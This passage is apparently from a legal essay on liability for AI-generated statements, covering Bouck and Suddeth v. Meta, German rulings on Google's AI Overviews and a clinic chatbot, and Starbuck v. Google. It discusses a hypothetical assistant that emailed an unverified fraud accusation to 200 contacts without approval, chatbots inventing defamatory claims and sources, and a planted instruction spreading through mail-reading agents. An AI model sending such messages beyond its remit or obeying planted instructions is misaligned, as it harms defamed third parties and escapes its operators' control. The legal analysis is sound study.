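According to the Northern District of California's *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings after clicking on advertisements in which well-known investors seemed to offer free stock tips. The advertisements led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended the shares. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days while the fraudsters' partners sold their holdings, then fell to 15 cents on 30 January 2025. The plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

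The investors sued Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over three tools it offers advertisers. Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative recombines an advertiser's own pictures and text for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new text. The investors alleged that the fraudsters used these tools to make at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America. The *Bouck v. Meta complaint* (2026) also alleges that Meta's tools showed people celebrities of their own race or ethnicity to make the advertisements more appealing.

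On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces much of the order. False statements made the advertisements unlawful, and the investors alleged that Meta's AI had written some of them. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied everything objectionable. Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week. The tool returned that offer and added lines the journalist had not suggested, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not produce such language without a fraudster's inspiration, but concluded that it was "still the creation of Meta".

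The experiment shows that the tool can write fraudulent text, but not that it wrote the advertisements that deceived these investors. Seeborg didn't need that proof yet, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The plaintiffs in the other case, the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), were financial professionals whom fraudsters had impersonated. John Suddeth, an adviser in Florida, found his name, photograph and invented quotations in advertisements for a Chinese healthcare company whose shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes in July 2025. Seeborg dismissed the complaint on the same day he let *Bouck* go forward.

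The advisers had alleged that the fraudsters uploaded the false material themselves and that Meta's software then found the people most likely to respond. They argued that amplifying a false message is a way of developing it. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and followed two Ninth Circuit rulings. One concerned a website that connected a drug buyer with a seller. The other concerned Grindr, a dating app where an underage boy met men who assaulted him. In both, the court treated the features that connected people as content neutral.

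The advisers also complained that Meta had done too little about scams it knew of. Under the Grindr ruling, a service has a duty to warn only if it knows of a conspiracy that operates independently of its publishing, and general knowledge that criminals use the service isn't enough. The advisers' contract claim didn't depend on treating Meta as a publisher, but it failed because Meta had only stated an aim to remove scams in its terms, without promising any specific action.

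The lawyers in the two cases made different allegations, but no court had found that Meta behaved differently in the two schemes. Seeborg gave the advisers 21 days to amend their complaint. If fraudsters also used Advantage+ Creative on Suddeth's picture, adding a few paragraphs alleging this might have changed the result.

Seeborg also had a precedent for Bouck in a case brought by Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire. Forrest had been complaining to Facebook since 2019 about advertisements that used his likeness to sell fraudulent investments. A California state court dismissed his case in 2022. After he amended it and Meta moved it to federal court, Judge P. Casey Pitts let it proceed in June 2024. Forrest had not explained clearly how Meta's tools worked, but he alleged that they affected the advertisements in ways that could have contributed to their illegality. Pitts thought this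 raised a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral, as quoted in Eric Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. The allegations in Bouck were stronger because they covered newly written text as well as changes to an advertisement's appearance.

### Creating a fraud or helping with one

If a company loses the Section 230 defence, the plaintiff must still prove an ordinary tort to hold the company liable, and what the company must have known depends on the tort. The Bouck investors sued Meta for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud, and Seeborg allowed all three claims to continue.

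Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, think Seeborg went further than necessary, because he could have said only that Meta had materially contributed to the fraudsters' advertisements. By calling the text Meta's own creation, he made it easier to sue Meta directly. Someone who aids a wrong is usually liable only if they know about it, but a company can be liable for its own false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. The lawyers' note mistakenly places the case in the Central District rather than the Northern.

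This difference is important, but they overstate its effect when they say a plaintiff would only need to show that the platform provided the tool. The plaintiff would also have to show that the tool wrote the false part and that the falsehood caused a loss. They also link material contribution too closely to aiding and abetting. Under Section 230, the question is whether Meta was partly responsible for the content. Tort law determines whether Meta must also have known that the content was false.

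Seeborg was surprisingly receptive to the investors' argument that Meta knew about the fraud. Subramanian's supposed advertisement offered free tips with daily returns of 30 to 40 percent, several times what the American stock market returns in an average year. Seeborg considered this so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's actual knowledge of the fraud from the advertisement having passed its review. Meta objected that software did most of the reviewing, but Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't plead ignorance because of that choice. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a fraudster typed the request into Advantage+ Creative.

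If other courts agreed, M's position would be weaker, since its computers process every word of the exchange about S even when its staff can read none of it. Goldman objects in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg dealt superficially with the question of when a machine knows something. Rebecca Tushnet adds in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Meta had no specific knowledge of these advertisements, and that the ruling penalizes it for reviewing advertisements automatically rather than not at all. That would bring back the incentive not to review content, which Congress tried to remove after the Prodigy case. Her objection is persuasive for the review system, which Meta could switch off, but weaker for Advantage+ Creative, which can't write an advertisement without processing the request.

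Even Seeborg's theory would help S little, because it depended on advertisements that anyone could recognize as fraudulent at a glance, and the claim about S looks like ordinary business news.

S would probably sue for negligence instead. Bouck is more helpful to S on that claim, though that may not last. Seeborg did not apply the usual restriction on claims for purely financial losses, because no contract between the investors and Meta covered the conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts this reasoning, since the California Supreme Court applied the restriction in 2019 to parties who had no contract with each other. O would make the same objection to S's claim.

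On 11 June, however, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with trading in listed securities. Meta had argued that if it helped write the advertisements, as the investors claimed, then the case was about its own false statements, which had led people to buy shares. The investors replied that the advertisements only brought them into chat groups and never named the company whose shares they bought. Seeborg thought they were trying to "have it both ways", because statements that had no influence on the purchases could not have caused the losses either. He left them free to refile under federal securities law, which Goldman doubts they will do. In July, another judge in the district followed Seeborg and dismissed two similar cases, Daigneau and Irving.

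The June ruling concerns securities, so it would not affect S. But it means the case that produced the March order ended before anyone had to prove who wrote what.

### Can a tool that writes be neutral?

Goldman's more basic objection is to the phrase "neutral tools", which the Roommates.com opinion used five times without defining and which judges have since stretched to mean many different things. He thinks no tool is neutral. He also compares Forrest's allegations with Goddard v. Google, a 2009 case in which Google kept its Section 230 protection even though it had allegedly made suggestions to advertisers that contributed to misleading advertisements.

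Baran and colleagues would keep the concept of a neutral tool and apply it to generative AI. A tool that writes sentences, like one that suggests keywords, works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, and what it writes depends on the user's request. Advantage+ Creative may treat all advertisers alike, but it still adds statements that they didn't supply. Under the Roommates.com test, the important question is whether those additions make an advertisement unlawful. A court could ask that question directly, without using the word "neutral".

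The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes a broader argument by a scholar named Arias. Arias accepts that developers train their own models but holds that everything the models produce originates with third parties, so the platform can't be the speaker. Arias would rather have policymakers than courts take the lead. As a general claim, this argument is too broad. Journalists also learned their words from other people, and nobody concludes that their articles are third-party content. The argument is much stronger when the output closely follows one identifiable page, as the warning about S did.

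American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the contrary view. Some people regard an AI search tool's output as the model's own speech because the tool selects relevant material, combines several sources and writes new text, sometimes distorting the originals. The piece treats such tools as something between distributors and authors. That is a fair description, but the statute has no intermediate category, so a company either shares responsibility for creating the content or does not.

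Higher courts have not settled the matter. The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230 when the Congressional Research Service reviewed how the statute applies to generative AI. Lower courts disagree even about recommendations. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, contrasts two rulings. In 2024, the Third Circuit allowed claims over TikTok's recommendations to a child, reasoning that a personalized feed can be the platform's own product. A New York appeals court, however, regarded recommendation algorithms as protected editorial functions in a 2025 ruling.

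According to the same survey, many lawsuits about conversational AI don't involve Section 230 at all. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court considered false statements by ChatGPT under ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its disclaimers meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. O might not be able to use this defense. The buyer may have seen a disclaimer in the assistant, but the 200 recipients saw only an email, and it was worded as a fraud warning, which encourages people to believe it.

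### A defence that may have to wait

Meta also appealed in a separate group of thousands of lawsuits, arguing that Section 230 spares a company from going to trial. These lawsuits allege that its platforms encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect young users. A defendant must normally wait until a case ends before appealing, with a narrow exception for those who have a right not to stand trial. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so Meta could not use the exception. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

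Critics think the ruling removes much of the statute's practical value. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the judges disregarded many earlier opinions, including the Ninth Circuit's own, that had used the words "immunity from suit". The court answered that none of those cases had decided this point about appeals. Judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, as Seeborg did in Suddeth. But if a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss, the company may have to go through evidence-gathering and a trial before an appeals court corrects the mistake. Meta can afford to wait, but for a small tool provider the wait could cost more than the 100,000 euros that S lost, so it might settle even with a good defence.

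A longer case also makes records more important. The defendant must prove a Section 230 defence. On the day of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Judge Pitts penalized Meta in the Forrest case for failing to preserve data about how its tools had altered advertisements. According to AFP's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case*, he found gross negligence but not an intent to cause harm. Where complete delivery records are missing, the court will now assume that people saw every alteration the tools created for an advertisement. Pitts reasoned that any sensible social media company would have known that such data was central to Section 230.

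O should take the same precaution. To show that its assistant added nothing to the claim about S, O would need both the page as T returned it and the email as the assistant wrote it, and M may not have kept either. A letter from S doesn't create liability under Zeran, but it could trigger a duty to keep these records, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the evidence.

### Quoting and rewriting the claim about S

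Suppose S sues T, O and M in California. In Forrest, Pitts held that Section 230 applies to any lawsuit in an American court, even if the relevant conduct happened abroad, so S could not avoid the statute by pointing out that the page or the buyer was in Europe.

T has a strong defence because it returned the page word for word and its ranking software resembles the targeting tools in Suddeth. The Third Circuit's reasoning about TikTok could weaken that defence, but T was answering a specific query and did not recommend the page unprompted.

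O's defence depends on how far its assistant changed the claim. Goldman suggests that Bouck can mean that Section 230 doesn't cover newly generated text but still covers verbatim copies of a user's material or of an indexed page. On that reading, O loses its protection if the assistant rewords the page. But O could answer that the statute covers "information", and the information that S was under investigation came entirely from the page. Rewording it would then be closer to correcting a user's spelling than to deleting the word "not". Bouck doesn't rule out this argument, because Meta's tool had allegedly added false statements of its own.

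| What the assistant sends | O's position under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| The page's sentence in quotation marks, with a link | Strong |
| The same claim in new words, with nothing added | Uncertain: good under Roommates.com, poor under the broad reading of Bouck |
| A statement that S has cheated its customers, when the page mentions only an investigation | Weak, because the assistant supplied the more serious accusation |

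The narrower reading of Bouck fits the material contribution test better, so O probably has the stronger argument if the paraphrase is faithful. That condition is hard for a language model to meet because summaries tend to drop qualifications. Changing "may be under investigation" to "is under investigation" could be enough to introduce a new falsehood in the assistant's version.

If O only quotes, it can rely on Batzel v. Smith (2003), a Ninth Circuit case. A handyman emailed the operator of a museum security newsletter to say that his client owned art stolen by the Nazis. The operator made small edits and sent the message to his subscribers. The court held that choosing and lightly editing the email did not make him its author, but that he was protected only if he could reasonably have thought the handyman meant it for publication. A public web page easily meets that condition. S might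 respond that O was more active than a website that leaves other people's posts up. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* excerpts a 2025 opinion in which a Texas appeals court describes the statute as protecting those who "passively" permit republication. But the newsletter's operator wasn't passive either. O would still have to be careful with its own words, such as a subject line reading "Fraud warning: S".

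It is odd that quotation marks could decide the case, since recipients who trust the assistant would cancel their orders whichever version they received, and S would lose the same amount. The rule may also encourage bad engineering, because a company would have the strongest defence if its agent copied pages verbatim, and a verbatim copy can include a planted instruction along with the claim. If some of the 200 recipients use agents to read their mail, those agents would then also receive the instruction to warn every contact.

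M's position is less clear than O's. Meta both built the tool in Bouck and ran the platform, so Seeborg had no reason to distinguish the company that trained a model from the company that used it. Here, M's model chose the words of the email, but O ran the model with its own instructions and software. Since (f)(3) allows for shared responsibility, a court could treat both as content providers. O might argue that it merely passed on text from M, "another" content provider, but that argument should fail if O's instructions shaped the message.

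S's other complaint, that O let a program write to 200 people based on an unknown web page, might avoid Section 230. In the Ninth Circuit, the statute bars a claim if the duty at issue would require a company to monitor third-party content. That would clearly bar a claim that O had a duty to check whether the page was true, but a claim that O had a duty to limit how many emails the assistant can send without approval might survive, because O could comply without reading them. O would reply that S is still complaining about publication, just as the plaintiff in the Grindr case was really complaining about messages between users. S's best answer is that an assistant with no limit on its outgoing mail is badly designed whatever the emails contain.

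## Google's AI Overviews in the Munich court and the European hosting exemption

In the European Union, a letter from S would matter more than it does under Section 230, because a service that stores other people's content can lose its protection once it knows the content is unlawful. But a court first has to decide whether the content is other people's. In May 2026, a court in Munich held that a false AI summary above Google's search results was Google's own statement. Four days later, a court in Berlin took nearly the opposite view of the same feature. The Munich summary contained accusations that appeared in none of its sources, whereas the Berlin summaries repeated what other websites said. S's case is like the Berlin one, since a web page did accuse S of fraud.

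### What European law protects

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation from 2022, exempts three activities from liability. Article 4 covers a *mere conduit*, such as an internet access provider, as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipients, or select or change the information. Article 5 covers *caching*, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up later transmissions. Article 6 covers *hosting*, the storage of information that a user of the service has supplied. A host is exempt if it doesn't know about the illegal content and acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, a host also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

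Article 8 bans any general duty on these services to monitor what they carry or look for signs of illegal activity. Otherwise, a government could defeat the exemption by requiring hosts to find out about everything they store. The DSA doesn't make anyone liable for a user's content, so a victim still needs a claim under national law. Article 6 still lets courts order an exempt host to stop an infringement.

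The Court of Justice of the European Union has limited the hosting exemption to services that don't play an "active role". In *Google France* (2010), brand owners complained that Google let advertisers use their trademarks as keywords. The court held that Google could rely on the exemption if its conduct was merely technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knew of nor controlled what it stored. Charging for the service didn't make Google active, but helping to draft the advertisements could. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court held that eBay played an active role if it helped sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers. The preamble to the DSA repeats this test and excludes information that comes from the service itself from the exemption.

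An AI summary is automatic, but a program that writes the text is hard to call passive. The DSA also leaves open which of the three categories a search engine belongs to, so Google's position was uncertain even before it added summaries.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice restricted the exemption in another way in *Russmedia*. Someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian classifieds website, saying that a woman offered sexual services and giving her photographs and telephone number. The website's operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator shared responsibility for her personal data. The operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. It couldn't use the hosting exemption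 to avoid these duties, however passive it was.

The ruling could matter a great deal for false statements about people, but it doesn't help S, because EU data protection law protects only human beings. The Munich court did not apply that law because the claimants were companies. If the page had accused S's managing director by name, the director might have had a data protection claim.

### What the overviews said

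In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I considered two AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its ordinary results. The claimants were the publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a related company that publishes books and magazines. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name and the German word for "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other companies and to subscription traps, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search on 26 January produced a second overview, which added that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls.

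Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishers. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" when someone typed the shop's name, so a customer who suspected nothing could have come across the accusation.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day, saying it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referring the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, a search still returned an overview with similar main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed and included a note not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

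Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It said the complaints hadn't shown one, because it couldn't know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. UTS (2026) describes this as the defence of a "passive conduit" under the DSA. But the DSA's exemption for conduits doesn't depend on notice, and the requirement of an obvious violation comes from German case law on search engines.

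### Why the Munich court attributed the text to Google

German law allows the victim of an unlawful statement to seek a court order against anyone who causes or contributes to the harm, even without fault. A *direct interferer* causes the harm itself, while an *indirect interferer* contributes to someone else's wrong and is liable only if it fails to make checks that a court can reasonably expect. Search engines are normally indirect interferers, but they become direct interferers if a sensible reader would think they have adopted the content as their own. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about finding this.

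The Munich court gave three reasons for treating Google as a direct interferer. First, the overviews answered the question in their own words and arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used. Second, they gave advice. Third, Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to answer for the result.

The court relied mainly on the fact that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing their names. Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers would have no effective remedy if Google were responsible only for obvious violations. They couldn't sue the owners of the source pages, who had never made these accusations, and Google could ignore any complaint that required careful investigation.

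Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court had refused to make search engines check pages before listing them, because people can't use the internet properly without search engines and a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court accepted this reasoning but found that it didn't apply to AI summaries, which are convenient but not essential because ordinary links already make the internet usable. Google could also check its own summary against the source pages without contacting anyone.

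The 2013 autocomplete ruling is harder to distinguish. The Federal Court of Justice regarded search suggestions as Google's own content, but held Google responsible only after it learned of a possible violation. Google could therefore argue that liability should require notice even for its own automatically generated content. The Munich court replied that an overview gives an answer, whereas autocomplete only suggests a question. This difference explains why an overview can do more damage, but not why Google should be liable before anyone complains.

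The court didn't have to settle this point. It acknowledged that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, and found that the publishers had complained by email and through the form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Once someone complains, Google can compare the summary with its sources, even if the falsehood isn't obvious from the summary alone. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the judgment may ultimately matter more than the finding that the text was Google's own.

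Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts have long accepted that some people read only the headlines, so a publisher can't defend a false headline by pointing to a correct article inside. The overview could be understood by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every source. This is persuasive, because Google can't reasonably promote the feature as a way to save time and also expect users to check the sources themselves. In Georgia, disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat the Walters claim, but the Munich court did not have to decide how much a prominent warning would have helped Google.

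### What the publishers won and lost

The court treated the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a judgment. German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions, but this one rested mainly on a nonexistent connection with other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not reflect anyone's conviction. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and it failed to.

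The order prohibits Google from repeating the listed claims, and each violation carries a fine of up to 250,000 euros. It also applies outside Germany. Google had argued that the overviews no longer appeared, but it had not signed a binding promise to stop, and the court thought the algorithms might produce the same statements again.

The publishers lost on two claims. One overview linked them to a debt collection agency, but the court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. They also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and used debt collection. The court found that neither overview contained this statement and that readers could at most infer it. This appears to be a mistake, since the overview of 20 January, as LG München I reproduces it, ends with almost exactly those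 words. PPC Land repeats the court's finding without mentioning the apparent mistake. Google had to pay 80 percent of the court costs and the two publishers 10 percent each.

According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle in June 2026 that Google would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, and German procedure doesn't allow such cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so Google's appeal can't go beyond Munich's Higher Regional Court unless the parties also fight a full lawsuit.

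### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

Other German courts had already considered false AI output under different laws. In September 2025, a group of doctors asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the dispute concerned competition law, which bars a dominant company from unfairly obstructing other businesses. The judges thought it "entirely possible" that a false overview could do this. But they rejected the application because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*.

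Later that month, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on X that Campact, a campaigning organization, received public money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact received none and that xAI must ensure Grok doesn't repeat the claim. The claim appeared on Grok's own X account, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes, so xAI would have had difficulty presenting itself as merely a search service.

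The ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm on 12 May 2026 is more useful for O because it concerned a company that had bought its chatbot from someone else. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had told a visitor that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The clinic argued that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which were correct.

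The court held the clinic liable for the chatbot's false answers as its own misleading advertising, not for failing to prevent a third party's wrongs. After the association complained, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The court took this to show that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot from the beginning. It also thought the clinic should have tested such an obvious question before launch. It did not decide whether the clinic would still be liable if a user provoked a false statement with a leading question.

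The Hamm court permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court of Justice to revisit the question in this case, but the clinic may not appeal. Even if it does, the case is about a company advertising its own services, so it may not settle how judges should treat a search engine.

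Vetrugno sees the four rulings as evidence that German courts are converging, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too broad, because none of the rulings establishes who is liable when an AI accurately summarizes someone else's lie. In Hamm and Munich, the AI invented the false statements, and Vetrugno describes the Hamburg statement as a fabrication too. In Frankfurt, the doctors lost their case.

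### When the summary matches its source

The Berlin case was closer to that situation. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of its scents. The overviews summarized websites that already made these comparisons. The court rejected the company's trademark claim because Google had not used the brand names in its own commercial communication. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to have created the content itself.

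The two judgments don't directly contradict each other on the law. A trademark claim requires the defendant to use the brand in its own business communication, which isn't necessary for a claim about reputation. The perfume company had also expressly declined to argue that Google had ignored a complaint. But the courts described the technology differently. The Munich court emphasized that only Google could influence the algorithms, whereas the Berlin court found that Google neither directed the content nor influenced the choice of sources.

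The Berlin court's description is hard to accept as a general account of AI Overviews. The perfume company had failed to show that Google favoured its advertisers, but Google still designed the system that ranks and summarizes pages. The court also thought the result depended only on which published information matched the search, which can't have been true of the overviews in the Munich case.

Munich's reasoning, on the other hand, becomes much weaker when a summary accurately repeats a published falsehood.

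| Munich's reason | The overview invents the claim | The overview accurately repeats a published claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google used its own words and structure | Applies | Still applies to a paraphrase, but hardly to a quotation |
| No source contained the claim | Applies | Does not apply |
| The victim has nobody else to sue | Applies | Does not apply in law, but the author may be impossible to find |
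| Google can check the overview against its sources | The check reveals the error | The check finds nothing wrong |

One passage in the Munich judgment suggests that paraphrasing is enough to make a statement Google's own. The overviews had accused the shop of demanding money from customers who had already paid, failing to unlock digital content and ignoring enquiries. Google produced customer reviews with similar complaints. The court replied that anonymous reviews didn't prove the accusations, and that Google had adopted the accusations by writing statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. Applied literally, this reasoning would make almost every AI summary the operator's own statement.

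A short passage is weak support for that conclusion. The court never found that the overviews reported the reviews accurately, and the same group of claims included the name changes that it had found in no source. The claims were also part of a text that the court had already attributed to Google for other reasons. A later court could reasonably apply the passage only to overviews that mix reviews with invented claims.

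Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that search engines have always processed other people's content automatically and that holding them directly liable for every summary could make them too restrictive. The argument is good when a summary matches its sources. An operator can check for a match automatically, but to check whether the sources are true, it would have to investigate the facts itself. The Federal Court of Justice refused to impose that task on search engines in 2018, and rewording a claim doesn't make it easier to investigate. Liability after a well-supported complaint would be a better rule for summaries that match their sources, but the operator should be liable from the start for claims that aren't in the sources.

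But an accurate summary has to include the source's identity and uncertainty. Someone who opens an anonymous page may distrust it because nobody signed it. If the summary only states that S is under investigation for fraud, readers lose that warning, and the accusation gains Google's or O's credibility. An accurate summary would state that the accusation comes from an unsigned page and that no other source confirms it.

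### O and T in a German court

O probably can't use any of the DSA's exemptions, whatever higher courts decide about AI Overviews. Its software started the transmission, selected 200 recipients and changed the text, so O fails all the conditions for a mere conduit. It isn't a host either, because the buyer asked for information about S and did not supply the accusation for O to store. Putting the accusation in quotation marks could win O the case in California, but in Europe O would still not be a mere conduit, because it chose to send the message and chose the recipients.

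Without an exemption, O is in much the same position as the clinic in Hamm. O can't blame M's model, because O chose the model, gave it instructions and connected it to the mail tool. The email presented the claim as a warning from O's assistant, and few recipients would have seen it as a search result. S would therefore have a good chance of getting a court order that stops O from repeating the accusation. O, like Google, might have to show that the accusation was true.

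S also wants 100,000 euros, and none of the German rulings awarded compensation for lost business. Damages generally require fault, unlike an injunction. Under section 824 of the German Civil Code, anyone who spreads a false fact that harms a business must pay damages if they should have known it was false. They are exempt if they didn't know and either they or the recipient had a legitimate interest in the communication. The buyer clearly had such an interest. Telling the 200 contacts is harder to justify unless they were doing business with S.

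O could also point out that the clinic in Hamm knew its own doctors' qualifications, whereas O had no information about S. A keyword filter could not have detected that the accusation was false. But O could have foreseen that an assistant for researching suppliers would come across accusations of fraud, and it could have required a person to approve any email that repeated one. As in California, S would have a stronger complaint about the email being sent than about the accusation being false.

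It remains unclear whether M is responsible. The Munich court relied on Google's decision to offer the AI and its influence over the algorithms, but in the example O offers the assistant and M trained the model. The Hamm court held the clinic responsible for its contractor's work and did not have to decide whether the contractor was also liable to outsiders.

T has the best defence because it returned the page unchanged, as an ordinary search engine does. German courts would probably treat it as an indirect interferer, with no duty to check the page before S complained. Even a letter a week earlier might not have been enough if it only denied the accusation, because the violation has to be obvious. A letter from the prosecutor confirming that there was no investigation would weaken T's position considerably. The Munich court dropped the requirement of an obvious violation for two reasons.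 Google could compare its own text with its sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy, because the source pages had never made the accusations. Neither reason applies to T, because it had written nothing to compare and S has a claim against the page's author, even though nobody can find that person. If T's tool had returned an AI-written summary instead, T would have its own text to compare with the page, and S could ask it to explain every difference.

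## Starbuck v. Google and what a complaint to the operator changes

Until S complains, O, T and M can all say they did not know the fraud claim was false. A complaint weakens that excuse, but how much depends on who received it, what it said and which country's law applies. The most developed American case on this point is a lawsuit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. He first complained to the company about its chatbot 20 months before its AI produced the statements he is suing over. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the case continue, although nobody has yet shown the court what his letters said.

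### Twenty-two statements after two letters

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge (Adams, 2026) accepted Starbuck's account only for the purpose of deciding Google's motion to dismiss. In that account, Starbuck found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He posted about it on X on 13 December and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, Google merged Bard into Gemini, its newer model, and Starbuck posted again. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned.

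Little is known about the next 17 months. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The first five of the 22 statements in the lawsuit date from 14 August, two weeks after the first letter and two days after the second. The last dates from 17 October, and he sued five days later.

Nine of the 22 statements accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, but the victims and circumstances varied. Four said he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and one said he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI also invented sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. If his letters mentioned the riot, Google had a specific claim to look for. He could hardly have warned Google about the shooting unless its AI had already produced that story.

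Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the lawsuit as being about Bard, but Google had dropped that name 18 months before the first of the 22 statements. Complaints about Bard are weaker evidence of what Google knew about the product that replaced it. Adams was still willing to consider the early complaints because Google had combined the two products and they might share a flaw.

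### Publication, actual malice and damages

Google made three arguments for dismissal. The first was that Starbuck had not shown *publication*, meaning that someone other than the person defamed received the statement. His main evidence was a statement, allegedly produced by the AI itself, that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google objected that he was relying on the output of an AI he had accused of habitually producing falsehoods. This is a good objection, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to such records and can easily make up a precise number. But Adams thought it at least possible that the figure was right. Starbuck also alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two other people had asked him about claims they had seen. His lawyer acknowledged that Starbuck would probably have to name them later.

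S would have a much easier time proving publication, because O's mail log lists all 200 recipients.

Google's second argument concerned *actual malice*. Both sides accepted for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that the people at Google responsible for the publication knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor, but probably no one at Google had read any of the 22 statements before a user did. A complaint can fill this gap by giving the facts to a person, who then decides whether to act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) makes the similar point that the malice to look for is in the company's response to a complaint, not in the AI.

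Google replied that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters said, had sent them to lawyers and not engineers, and had never explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams rejected all three objections at this stage. The letters might have listed the same 22 claims, and they might have reached people who could have stopped those claims and chose not to. The legal department might share responsibility, since running an AI product is a team effort. Google cited no precedent that required Starbuck to explain how to fix the problem.

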